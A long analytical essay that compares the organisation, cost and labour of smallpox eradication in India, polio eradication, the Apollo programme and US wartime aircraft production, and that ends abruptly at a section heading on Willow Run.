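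The early smallpox vaccine was a liquid that lost its strength in the heat. Scientists had perfected a heat-stable version by the 1920s, but it was difficult to make and few countries used it. The industrialised countries nevertheless eliminated smallpox at home by the 1950s as their health services improved, so the vaccine was evidently good enough where someone could deliver it before it lost its strength. Poorer and hotter countries needed huge amounts of freeze-dried vaccine, a powder that survives heat until the vaccinator adds liquid. In 1966–67 India's four production institutes made enough for about 20 million people, in a population of some 500 million. The Soviet Union sent about half a million vials a month, but several Indian states still had to use the liquid vaccine.

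Vaccinators also needed a better tool. *India and the Himalayan Area*, another chapter of the same history by Fenner and colleagues, describes the rotary lancet, the standard tool in India until 1970. The vaccinator sterilised it in boiling water or a flame, twisted its toothed end into the skin through a drop of vaccine, and then had the patient wait 15 minutes. A helper carried the kit, and the pair seldom vaccinated more than 25 people a day. The wounds often went septic, and people offered many vaccinators money not to vaccinate them.

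In 1970 Indian vaccinators began to switch to the bifurcated needle, which holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs, though some health units were still using lancets in 1974. The new needle made the procedure much simpler, and the vaccinators' helpers gradually disappeared, which roughly halved the labour. The vaccinators could also have worked faster, but they were used to the old pace, so the number of vaccinations a day hardly rose.

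A global campaign also needed money and staff. In 1958 a Soviet delegate proposed that all countries eradicate smallpox together, and the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), agreed unanimously a year later. But the Assembly set aside no special funds, and until 1966 WHO had at most about six medical officers working specifically on smallpox. In 1966 the Assembly approved $2.4 million for the coming year by a very narrow margin, and an intensified programme began in January 1967. Smallpox was then infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries.

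Health authorities in India did not know where most smallpox patients were. Village headmen or watchmen were supposed to report each case to the local health centre, but studies in the early 1970s showed that official reports covered less than 5 per cent of cases. Some families hid patients to avoid vaccination or a crowded hospital. Health workers also concealed cases, because their superiors took an outbreak as proof of bad work and punished them for it.

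### Finding cases instead of vaccinating everyone

In 1962 India began trying to eradicate smallpox by vaccinating 80 per cent of its population within two or three years. Planners expected the virus to die out once that many people were immune. A staff of more than 13,000 went from house to house, and by 1966 they had recorded 440 million vaccinations, roughly one for every person in the country.

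In one area of New Delhi, 346 people caught smallpox between December 1962 and May 1963, even though the number of vaccinations had passed 80 per cent of the population. Surveys showed that the vaccinators had reached only 63 per cent of the residents and successfully protected 54 per cent. They had falsified some records and repeatedly vaccinated the people who were easiest to find. Some schoolchildren received the vaccine every six months, while younger children and the poorest families, who caught smallpox most often, received none. The planners responded by raising the target to 100 per cent.

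Surveillance and containment starts with the patients instead. Health workers go to villages, schools and markets with a photograph of a child with smallpox and ask whether anyone has seen such a rash. When they find a case, they isolate the patient, usually at home, because hospitals were so bad at isolation that programme staff called them "smallpox transmission hospitals". They vaccinate the household and the people living around it, who are most likely to fall ill next. They also ask whom the patient met between 7 and 17 days before the illness began. One of those people must have passed on the virus, and may lead the team to an unreported outbreak. Each outbreak stays on a list until a team has returned and found no new cases for four weeks, or six under later rules.

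The method suited smallpox unusually well. The virus had no animal host, the rash was easy to recognise, and people without symptoms did not infect others. One vaccination gave long-lasting protection. A team could stop an outbreak by finding every patient and vaccinating everyone nearby.

The first large successes came in western and central Africa, where 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years of January 1967. Staff there also learned that the disease spread more slowly than most people had thought. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Reassessing the Foundations of Smallpox Eradication*, are wary of the official American account, in which a few visionaries developed the method in Africa and small groups of Americans then carried it from country to country. *Multifaceted contributions*, a history of health workers in the Indian campaign, gives more weight to careful dealings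 with each community and to locally hired temporary workers.

In theory, the redesigned campaign required far fewer vaccinations than vaccinating the whole population. By 1975, Indian teams were vaccinating everyone within a mile of an outbreak, which meant 4,000 to 5,000 people in the countryside and about 80,000 in a city. They dealt with 308 outbreaks that year. Even if a fifth of those had been in cities, the teams would have needed to vaccinate only about 6 million people, or 1 per cent of the population.

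In practice India kept vaccinating the general population too. Its health workers recorded 123 million vaccinations in 1974 and 87 million in 1975, not far below the totals of the early 1960s. Nepal also combined the two methods. According to the Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*, in 1971 it began both searching for cases and running month-long mass campaigns that reached 6 million people a year. General vaccination presumably slowed the virus and made each outbreak easier to contain. The new method therefore removed only the part of the work at which the mass campaign had failed, which was reaching the last and least accessible people before the virus did.

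### A hundred thousand searchers

By mid-1973, smallpox remained endemic in only five countries, and India was the most populous. Its government and WHO decided to send health workers to every village in India. The 1971 census had counted 575,721 villages. The figures in *India and the Himalayan Area* show how the effort grew. A "state search" here means one complete search of one state or territory.

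| Year | Workers per search, all India | State searches | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 63,890 | 40 | 88,114 |
| 1974 | 80,847 | 140 | 188,003 |
| 1975 | 116,829 | 184 | 1,436 |

The early searches were poor. Fenner and colleagues recount in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* that supervisors claimed to have covered 90 per cent of the villages in the first search, while independent teams found that searchers had visited fewer than half. Even so, the October 1973 search found 9,815 cases in the northern states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, which had reported 488 the week before. Better counting therefore accounted for some of the rise in reported cases up to 1974. The programme then had assessors visit 3 million households after each search, and searchers had to return to any area where they had missed more than 15 per cent of the villages.

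In the spring of 1974 the smallpox campaign nearly collapsed. Airline and railway workers went on strike, the price of petrol doubled, and drought and then floods drove infected refugees across Bihar. By the end of May India had 8,664 known outbreaks. The country's most senior health official still believed in mass vaccination, and Bihar's health minister wanted to return to it. An Indian doctor changed the minister's mind, for at least a month, by saying that when a house caught fire in the doctor's home village, people threw water on that house and not on all the others.

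Containment was the weak point because teams had been vaccinating only the 20 to 30 nearest households, and they came by day, when many people were out in the fields. From August 1974 they had to list everyone in the 500 houses around a rural case and keep returning until they had vaccinated them all. Later they camped in the village and hired four guards for each infected house, two by day and two by night. The teams barricaded back doors after visitors used them to avoid the guards.

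The number of active outbreaks fell to 285 by the end of December. That drop alone is weak evidence, because smallpox always declined in India during the monsoon. The further drop to 40 between January and March is much stronger evidence, because the virus normally spread fastest in those months.

In April 1975, 115,000 workers spent a week going from house to house across India. That is about 800,000 days of work, or two months' labour for the entire staff of the old mass campaign. The University of Michigan Library's *India Engages the Pandemic* quotes a higher estimate for late 1974, in which more than 130,000 people visited all 100 million Indian households in six days each month. Each worker would have had to visit about 125 households a day, which is feasible, since a searcher in a town could manage 150. With the roughly 81,000 workers that Fenner and colleagues give for 1974, the figure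 would have been more than 200 a day. Searches of every house probably became possible only as the workforce grew.

India's last smallpox patient was Saiban Bibi, a homeless woman from Bangladesh who fell ill in May 1975 while begging on a railway platform in Assam. During part of her illness, the station sold 4,535 tickets to 68 towns and cities. Staff vaccinated people around the station and the hospital and searched for cases along the railway. Nobody else caught the disease, which surprised the campaign's historians. To check for remaining cases, workers searched 110 million households between March and November 1976 and found no smallpox.

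An itemised estimate for 1975 gives a rough idea of how much of this kind of work was thinking. It put the cost of containing one typical outbreak at about $2,700. The epidemiologist who directed the operation accounted for 9 per cent of that cost and about 1 per cent of the labour, based on the days listed in the estimate. Petrol and jeeps accounted for 38 per cent of the cost. Guards, searchers, vaccinators and their supervisors did most of the remaining labour. The estimate leaves out the planners in New Delhi and Geneva, but they were few, as WHO never had many more than 100 smallpox staff worldwide.

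### Who paid, and who cooperated

Eradicating smallpox was cheap, at roughly $300 million in total. Fenner and colleagues put international spending between 1967 and 1979 at $98 million and estimate that the affected countries spent about $200 million of their own. The total is less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project cost, and a dollar in the 1970s was worth much less than in the 1940s. Smallpox had been costing the world more than $1.35 billion a year, mostly through early deaths. The United States, the largest donor, now recoups its entire contribution every 26 days.

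Governments were still reluctant to pay. In January 1974 the Indian programme had enough money for only two or three more months, and it survived on $900,000 of WHO funds that China had just declined. A few months later it was short again. Dr Grasset of the WHO smallpox programme then happened to hear from a Swedish colleague that Sweden had money to spare because another project in India had been cancelled. Sweden eventually gave $10 million. With better planning, the programme might have found this money sooner, but it still could not have forced governments to give it.

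The Cold War hindered smallpox eradication less than might be expected. The Soviet Union gave India 650 million doses of vaccine, and the United States gave India the equivalent of $23 million in rupees earned from food sales there. The two rivals could contribute separately, which required little trust between them. Both also gained from eradication, because a traveller could bring smallpox into any country.

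Villagers had less obvious reasons to report smallpox, since doing so might bring strangers to vaccinate them. The programme began to pay for reports. At first the rewards had little effect, because health workers kept quiet about them, hoping to claim the money themselves. Organisers then offered 50 rupees to the villager and another 50 to the health worker who took the report. After the last case, they raised the reward to 1,000 rupees, about four months' wages for a labourer.

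Beggars were harder to isolate because they had to beg to eat. Stephen Jones, an American epidemiologist, rented a house for an infected family and bought them rice after officials had rejected the idea. WHO later accepted the practice, and hundreds of families stayed in isolation because they received food.

Some staff used force. In Jamshedpur, a steel town in Bihar, they barricaded the main roads and let nobody pass without a vaccination. In the village of Painathi, in 1975, a team climbed over a family's walls and vaccinated everyone inside against their will. The family later hid the return of a mother and her baby, whom the team had never seen. The baby caught smallpox, and the doctor in charge found out only by tricking his way into the house. Forced vaccination could protect people, but it made them less willing to report later cases, and the whole method depended on reports. Resentment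 of such raids may also have harmed later vaccination campaigns, though that is hard to measure.

### Why polio is harder

Polio is a virus that mainly affects young children and can paralyse or kill them. Cases caused by the naturally occurring, or wild, virus have fallen by 99.9 per cent since 1988, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026). Two of the three wild types no longer exist, but type 1 persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

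Most people infected with polio show no symptoms. Fenner and colleagues wrote in 1988 that the virus paralyses only one infected person in 1,000 or more. The usual estimate today is closer to one in 200, but by either estimate, when one child is paralysed, hundreds of other people have probably carried the virus unnoticed. Vaccinating the people around that child therefore comes too late. Health workers have to vaccinate nearly every child repeatedly, an approach that failed against smallpox in India.

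Looking for the virus also takes more work. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reported that Afghan health workers investigated 4,325 cases of sudden paralysis during the first 32 weeks of 2026, and that laboratories confirmed 19 of them as wild polio. Pakistan had only three confirmed cases by then, but 118 of its sewage samples had contained the virus.

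The oral polio vaccine is easy to give as drops in a child's mouth, but it needs refrigeration until shortly before use, and each child needs at least three doses. It also contains a live, weakened virus, which can keep spreading among children where few are immune until it regains the ability to paralyse. Such vaccine-derived cases appeared in Somalia and Sudan in 2026. An incomplete vaccination campaign can therefore create new outbreaks, which was not a danger with smallpox.

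All this makes the polio campaign very large. A single national drive in Pakistan aims to reach 45 million children, and in 2026 health workers vaccinated more than 168 million children in 22 countries. Rotary International, a federation of service clubs, has committed more than $3 billion to the effort, according to UA.News' *Pakistan records seven cases of wild poliovirus since start of year* (2026). Even after adjusting for inflation, that is probably more than the world spent on eradicating smallpox.

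There were 48 wild polio cases in 2026 by late October, 42 in Afghanistan and six in Pakistan, according to VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026). The Pakistan Medical Association counts seven in Pakistan for 2026. In all of 2025 there were 52 cases, 21 in Afghanistan and 31 in Pakistan.

### The CIA's vaccination drive

In July 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. The Taliban had been spreading anti-vaccine rumours since the early 2000s, and could now point to a real plot that involved Pakistani doctors.

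Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, used a household survey to estimate the damage, comparing children born before and after the news broke, between January 2010 and July 2012. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they explain that they expected parents to be more willing to believe the Taliban in districts where Islamist parties had more support. They measured the change in vaccination rates in those districts and subtracted the change in districts where the parties had less support. For example, if the rate fell by 20 percentage points in the first group and by 5 in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of 15 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed vaccination rates equally across the country.

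They found that vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts with strong Islamist support, relative to the others. An earlier version of the study reported a fall of 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation (a measure of how much districts differ) of additional support. Both are large effects for a single news story and the propaganda that followed it.

The method assumes that vaccination rates in the two groups of districts would otherwise have changed in the same way. It also cannot separate the effect of the CIA's deception from that of the Taliban's use of it, or detect any distrust that grew equally everywhere, so the total harm could be greater than the estimate. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the rate fell further for girls than for boys, which suggests that parents were deciding which children to vaccinate. Frightened vaccinators staying away is therefore unlikely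 to be the main explanation, since their absence would have affected boys and girls alike. The Taliban's rumours included a claim that the vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslim children, which may have worried the parents of girls more.

### What planning could fix

Bad organisation caused much of the delay in the smallpox campaign, and the staff corrected a good deal of it. A foreign jeep took 12 to 18 months to arrive, but managers could seldom predict their needs more than six months ahead, so in India WHO bought local jeeps. Field staff got cash advances for petrol and repairs. Simple targets, such as finding three quarters of outbreaks within 14 days of the first case, showed which districts were failing. A very capable planner, human or AI, might have thought of the village search in 1962 instead of 1973, and of sharing the reward with health workers before the first version of the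 reward failed. India reported more than 400,000 cases in those eleven years, and the true number was many times higher.

War also delayed smallpox eradication. A better plan could not have stopped the wars, though it could have put vaccinators at more border crossings. Bangladesh, then East Pakistan, had stopped smallpox in 1970, but refugees brought it back after the civil war that led to independence, and the country's last case came in October 1975. Ethiopian teams contained their last outbreak in August 1976, but fighting and displacement carried the virus into Somalia, which delayed eradication by another 14 months.

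Attackers in Pakistan have also killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025*. The government sends thousands of police officers with the vaccinators, and officials say the last drive of 2025 reached more than 98 per cent of the children it targeted. The virus survives mainly in a few areas that are difficult or dangerous to enter. Better science could make vaccination visits less frequent. If a polio vaccine gave lasting protection in one dose and needed no refrigeration, teams would not have to ask for families' trust and risk attack as often.

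Vaccinators in Afghanistan have the same vaccine as those in Pakistan but less access to children. In September 2024 the Taliban government banned house-to-house vaccination, and families now have to bring their children to a mosque or another fixed site. The country had two polio cases in 2022 and six in 2023, before the ban, and 42 in the first ten months of 2026. The ban is unlikely to be the only cause of the increase. A former UNICEF official also blames poor public awareness and malnutrition, and Pakistan's case count rose to 74 in 2024 before falling again. But a team at a mosque can vaccinate only the children whose parents bring them, and the Indian surveys of the 1960s had already shown which children such a campaign misses.

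## The Apollo programme

Apollo, the American programme that landed twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, needed about 400,000 people. Almost all of them were paid to take part, whereas polio vaccination depends on the consent of nearly every family with small children. The difficulty for Apollo was getting thousands of firms to make millions of parts that would work together the first time, because nobody can stop a rocket in flight to repair it.

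President Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May 1961, when the United States had 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, a little over eight years later.

### People and money

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*.

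| Purpose | Cost (billions of dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Launch vehicles | 9.4 | 36% |
| Spacecraft | 8.1 | 31% |
| Ground facilities, salaries and overhead | 5.2 | 20% |
| Development and operations | 3.1 | 12% |

Buildings and other ground facilities were only part of the third line. Apollo11Space's *The Cost of Apollo* reproduces a 1973 breakdown by NASA, the American space agency, that lists them at $1.8 billion, or 7 per cent of a slightly smaller total. By comparison, plant took 73 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money. The bomb project had to create an industry to produce a small amount of metal, whereas Apollo could use an existing aircraft industry and needed only fifteen of its largest rocket, the Saturn V.

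NASA received about 4.4 per cent of the federal budget in 1966, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 5.3 per cent for 1965, probably because it uses a narrower definition of the budget. Apollo and the missions that prepared for it made up a little over half of NASA's spending in those years.

At the peak, 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities worked on NASA's projects, according to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. These figures cover all of NASA's work, so the usual figure of 400,000 for Apollo alone is probably somewhat high. Apollo11Space's *The Hidden Army Behind Apollo* quotes the writer Charles Fishman's count of some 20,000 companies. The programme office itself had to manage only about 500 of these as contractors, and most of the others must have supplied those firms.

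Apollo kept its workers far better than the Manhattan Project did. Contractors at the Florida launch site lost between 14 and 25 per cent of their staff a year around the time of the first landing, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. The builders of Oak Ridge and Hanford had lost about the same share every month.

Congress's support was harder to keep. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, worried that enthusiasm would fade once the shock of early Soviet successes in space had passed. He tried to get a long-term commitment, but largely failed. He then used Apollo's contracts to build a constituency that would defend the programme. Politics also influenced where NASA built its facilities. The new centre for crewed spaceflight went to Houston, home of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee that controlled NASA's budget.

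### A smaller rocket

Apollo's largest saving from a redesign probably came before anyone had built much. In 1961 NASA's planners expected to fly one large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back, which would have required a rocket called Nova, with eight F-1 engines in its first stage, the part that lifts the rocket off the ground. NASA's *Project Apollo*, a documentary history, describes how John Houbolt, an engineer at the agency's Langley laboratory, campaigned for a different plan called lunar orbit rendezvous. The main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back to it. Landing a ship on the Moon and lifting it off again takes fuel that the rocket has to carry from Earth, so leaving the main ship in orbit greatly reduced the weight at launch.

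Houbolt thought that a rocket with two F-1 engines would be enough. The Saturn V needed five, with little weight to spare, but Nova would have had eight. Nobody built a Nova, so we don't know how much money this saved.

Webb told Kennedy that the choice rested on more than a million hours of study. At its peak, the programme's workforce put in that many hours in one ordinary morning. Getting people to agree took much longer. NASA's managers at first wanted to discipline Houbolt for bypassing them in writing, and the rocket team in Alabama preferred to assemble the spacecraft in orbit around the Earth. That team changed its position in June 1962, but then Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, objected. He and Webb argued about it within earshot of reporters while the president was touring a NASA site. The decision became final in November 1962, eighteen months after Kennedy's speech.

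Faster analysis might have removed some of that delay. But Wiesner also asked which method would be more useful for later military work in space, and whether the plan allowed enough weight for radiation shielding that might be needed. Webb conceded that nobody could prove the answer in advance.

### Making the parts fit

In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), Owen Morris, who managed the lunar lander, remembers communication and coordination as the biggest challenge. He explains that engineers accustomed to small projects, where they knew almost everyone, suddenly had tens of thousands of colleagues.

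NASA coordinated the work through systems engineering, dividing the machine into parts that separate teams could build and checking that the parts would work together. Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third, while IBM supplied the unit that guided the rocket. Wherever two firms' hardware met, an interface control document specified the bolts, wiring, loads and signals at the joint. Boeing could then change the inside of its stage without consulting North American, but a board had to review any change at the joint for its effects on weight, cost and schedule.

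Planners also drew the schedule as a network of linked tasks and used computers to find the longest chain. A delay to a task outside that chain did not hold up the programme until it had used up the task's slack, so managers could tell which late items mattered. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, headed a central office with authority over everything from design to spare parts. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, the managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as linked. Kennedy had fixed the date, and the crews' safety required reliability, so they let the cost rise.

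The rocket's parts had to be extremely reliable. In an account for Apollo Explorer, Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket team, explains that engineers gave each part a probability of working, based on tests, and multiplied these to get a figure for the whole rocket, which had to stay above 0.99. If each part had a probability of 0.9999998, a rocket with 50,000 parts would come to almost exactly 0.99, but one with a million parts would come to about 0.82. The designers therefore duplicated parts where necessary, so that one broken part would not end the mission.

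Reliability also depended on whether the contractors could be trusted. Von Braun's engineers took apart each Saturn V second stage that North American delivered, which nearly stopped production. Webb told them to stop and trust American industry. At the meeting that followed, one engineer held up a rag that the team had found inside a stage. They agreed on a rule that NASA would spend a tenth of its funding on keeping enough in-house expertise to check contractors' work.

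Such checking could also offend people. When NASA hired General Electric, the agency's field centres welcomed help with testing, but Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* reports that they resisted the idea of a contractor telling government engineers how to put their vehicles together.

### All the stages at once

In September 1963 NASA staff warned George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, that the first landing might not come until late 1971, as *What If Apollo Astronauts Could Not Ride the Saturn V Rocket?* (2015) recounts. The plan then was to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top, then add each working upper stage once the one below it had proved itself. Mueller ordered that the first Saturn V fly with all three stages working and a real spacecraft on board.

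Von Braun's team thought this reckless but could not answer Mueller's arguments. Water is much denser than liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water in place of its upper stages would be shorter and behave differently in the air. If the team filled the tanks with hydrogen to get the shape right, it might as well burn the hydrogen and learn from the result.

The landing came on the sixth flight, and von Braun writes that under the old plan it might have come on the seventeenth. The programme finished more than two years before the late-1971 date in the warning, or about 1.3 times as fast. But that date was a forecast, and NASA might have found other ways to catch up. The editorial note to Mueller's *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963) puts the gain more cautiously at several months or more. Mueller was also taking a risk. The third stage failed to restart on the second flight, and he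 still sent a crew on the next one. American Spacecraft's *Building Saturn* lists 32 launches of the Saturn family and no failures, so it evidently counts that flight as a success.

The shortcut also relied on a lot of physical equipment. NASA had built a stand in Alabama that could hold down the complete first stage while all five engines fired at full thrust. The noise could break nearby windows, so the team ran these tests only in suitable weather. Before a Saturn V flew, engineers had fired each of its stages on the ground.

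### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union's moon rocket, the N1, also flew with all its stages from its first flight, but its builders had no such stand. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had launched the first satellite and the first person into space. Soviet leaders committed to a landing only in 1964, three years after Kennedy, and their programme had much less money than Apollo.

It was also less unified. Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, disagreed with Korolev about fuels and refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, a designer of aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were much smaller than the F-1, so the N1's first stage needed thirty of them. A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, was running a separate project to fly around the Moon.

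To save time and money, Korolev decided not to build a test stand for the whole first stage. Kuznetsov's engines could not be reused after firing, so engineers tested a sample from each batch and installed the rest untested. Nobody had run all thirty engines together when the first N1 took off in February 1969. It failed, and so did the next three. The second fell back and destroyed its launch pad in July 1969, less than three weeks before Armstrong's landing. The fourth, in November 1972, broke up a few seconds before its first stage was due to finish. The engineers learned from each failure, and they had improved engines ready for a fifth attempt in 1974, when the government put Glushko in charge of the organisation and he stopped the project.

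Money and coordination are hard to separate in this story. More money could have bought a test stand, and the programme might then have found the faults on the ground. But it would not have made Glushko build the engines, and some of the money available went to a rival. A lack of engineering talent is an unlikely explanation, because Kuznetsov's later engines were good enough that an American company bought dozens of them in the 1990s. The N1 shows that talented engineers can fail because they lack equipment and agreement. One failure and one success are too few to say how much money and coordination each contributed.

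### Rebuilding an engine from its drawings

In 2012 NASA was looking for a booster for its next large rocket, and some young engineers at its Alabama centre wanted to understand the F-1. The drawings had survived, despite a popular story that NASA had lost them, but they did not fully describe the engines. Welders and machinists in the 1960s had adjusted each engine by hand to make it work, and had kept many of their tricks in their heads or in private notes. Most had since retired or died. Their knowledge was tacit, like that of weapons designers.

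The engineers took apart a stored F-1 engine, scanned the pieces and made a computer model of the engine as it was actually built. In January 2013 they fired a refurbished gas generator, the burner that drives the engine's fuel pumps.

They never tried to build a complete copy, so how long that would have taken is unknown. The companies that hoped to sell NASA a new F-1 proposed a simplified version with far fewer parts, which modern machines could make without most of the old handwork. NASA did not buy it. Losing the welders' knowledge was a serious obstacle to building an exact copy, but a much smaller obstacle to building a new engine on the same principles.

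### Falcon 9 and the cost model

A much-quoted comparison suggests that a different organisation can build a rocket for a fraction of the usual cost. SpaceX, a private company, developed its Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million, after spending about $90 million on a smaller rocket that contributed to it. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* reports that NASA verified both figures. NASA's analysts had also put the Falcon 9's technical details into their cost model, which predicts the price of new hardware from past projects. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives the results of two runs, one with settings for a traditional NASA programme and one with settings for a commercial programme.

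| Estimate (millions of 2010 dollars) | Traditional approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 3,977 | 1,695 |
| After a visit to SpaceX | 1,383 | 443 |

The first version put the cost of the traditional approach at ten times the $390 million that SpaceX spent. But it counted the weight of some structures as electronics, among other mistakes, and took too little account of parts that SpaceX had reused or bought off the shelf. With corrected inputs, the ratio is about 3.5. Zapata's paper, which uses data up to 2017, still gives a range of four to ten times, so it relies on the uncorrected figures.

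The corrected estimate for the traditional approach includes $483 million for the contractor's fee, programme support and unexpected problems, while the commercial estimate includes nothing for these items. Without them, the traditional approach costs about $900 million, or twice the commercial estimate. Some of them are real costs of working in the traditional way, so a fair ratio of traditional to commercial cost is probably between 2 and 3.5.

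A deeper weakness is that the model's database held 149 missions but no commercial projects, as McAfee, Culver and Naderi (2011) report in *NASA Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM)*. To represent a commercial approach, analysts changed settings such as oversight, stability of requirements and team efficiency. The result came within 13 per cent of the value of SpaceX's agreement with NASA, but SpaceX had already announced its costs when the analysts revised their inputs, which makes the match less impressive.

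It is also not known exactly why SpaceX spent so little, because NASA made no detailed analysis of the gap. SpaceX credited a smaller workforce, less infrastructure and doing most of the work itself, since it estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor really cost three to five dollars. It also built on fifty years of rocket development by others, including a type of fuel injector that had flown on Apollo's lander. SpaceX is also one of the companies that succeeded, whereas Rocketplane Kistler, which NASA backed in the same programme, never delivered a rocket.

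Even halving the cost is a large saving for a change that needed no new physics. SpaceX says the saving came mainly from employing fewer people, and that much of the work it avoided was supervision and paperwork. An AI that could take over such work might bring similar savings to other organisations, if they were willing to give up their layers of management.

### Artemis

In 2004 President George W. Bush told NASA to return people to the Moon by 2020. As of December 2026 nobody had landed there since 1972. NASA's current programme, Artemis, sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, more than three years after its first flight, which had no crew. In February NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had added a test before the landing. Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA abruptly adds a new step to its path to moon landing* that Isaacman argued Apollo had worked up to its landing through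 many flights, whereas Artemis was trying to go almost directly to the surface.

The extra flight, Artemis III, is due in 2027. Its crew will stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with test versions of SpaceX's and Blue Origin's landers. In late October, NASA had not set a firm date, according to *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (Wall, 2026). Astronauts were inspecting their spacecraft in November, according to NASA's *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion* (2026). The landing is planned for 2028, but oversight officials doubt that date. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Shares Early Planning for Artemis III* (2026) reported that the landers and spacesuits were holding up the schedule. Both landers were to be refuelled in space with extremely cold propellants, a process nobody had yet demonstrated.

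NASA began Artemis with everything learned from Apollo and far better computers, but Artemis is taking longer. Money is an obvious reason, since NASA now gets less than half of one per cent of the federal budget. The Planetary Society observes that Apollo, unlike most later programmes, had the money it needed when it needed it. Artemis is also more ambitious, because NASA wants to stay on the Moon. But some of the delay was avoidable. NASA (2026) reports that its engineers redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months, for roughly a tenth of what an outside supplier had quoted, and that it has halved the time needed to prepare hardware for Artemis III.

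### How much of Apollo was thinking

NASA classed nearly 80 per cent of Apollo's spending as research and development. That label is misleading because it covers building the rockets as well as designing them.

Zapata's figures allow a better estimate of development's share of the spacecraft's cost. In 2017 dollars, the lunar lander cost about $14.8 billion to develop and about $730 million per lander to make. Ten flew, so development was about two thirds of the combined cost. The same calculation for the main spacecraft, fifteen of which flew with crews, gives about 70 per cent. Both shares are rough, since Zapata's range for a single lander is $400 million to $1 billion.

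Development made up about two thirds of the spacecraft's cost, but it included technicians, test models and fuel, so the share spent on thinking was smaller. If half of the development money paid for thinking, that share was about a third, compared with at most 8 per cent for research in the bomb project. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the cost of thinking would then have lowered the spacecraft's cost by a factor of about 1.5.

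However, the engineers often had to test hardware to work out a design. Early F-1 engines sometimes developed violent pressure waves that destroyed them within a fraction of a second, and no theory could predict which designs would be stable. The engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to create these waves, and changed the injector, the plate that sprays in the fuel, until the waves died away by themselves. This took several years and many full-scale firings. The thirteen Saturn Vs that flew used 65 of the resulting engines, and none of the engines failed.

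## American war production, 1940–1945

American factories delivered almost 300,000 military aircraft between July 1940 and August 1945, whereas Apollo needed fifteen Saturn V rockets. Engineers already understood the technology behind nearly all of these aircraft. The difficulty was making them in quantity, because the industry still built planes largely by hand and an order for fifty counted as large.

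In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, gives the output for each year.

| Year | Military aircraft | Growth on previous year | Heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 2.8 times | 61 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 times | 313 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 times | 2,576 |
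| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 times | 9,485 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 times | 16,045 |

Growth slowed in 1944 mainly because the armed forces needed fewer planes than the factories could have built. The planes also got heavier, so output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944. The workforce grew perhaps 16-fold, so each worker produced about 2.8 times as much by weight. Labour per pound of aircraft fell by nearly two thirds because of new methods and, probably, larger planes.

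According to the official history, new techniques contributed more than any other factor. By this arithmetic, hiring contributed more than the techniques did, but the hiring depended on them. Assembly lines divided the work into steps that unskilled people could learn quickly, whereas the industry could not have trained two million traditional aircraft mechanics in time.

### A slow start

British and French orders helped American industry before the US government acted. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history, estimates that these orders, placed in 1939 and 1940, brought peak production forward by as much as a year.

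The American programme then stalled over money. In June 1940 Congress lowered the profit limit on aircraft contracts from 12 to 8 per cent, and manufacturers refused to sign. They also feared that a short emergency would leave them with expensive, empty factories. Seven weeks after Congress had funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. In October Congress replaced the limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms write off new plants against tax within five years. The government eventually paid 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants.

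Car companies were reluctant to give up a good civilian market, and aircraft companies did not want them as competitors. Henry Ford refused to make Rolls-Royce engines because some would go to Britain. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-plane plants authorised since June 1940 had finished a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Older factories, many of them with large extensions, built most of the planes made in 1942.

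The designs were mostly old too. By January 1941, engineers had started work on all twelve of the major combat planes covered in the official history. The five designed after 1938 took about three years on average to get from the first drawings to the 500th plane.

### Willow Run

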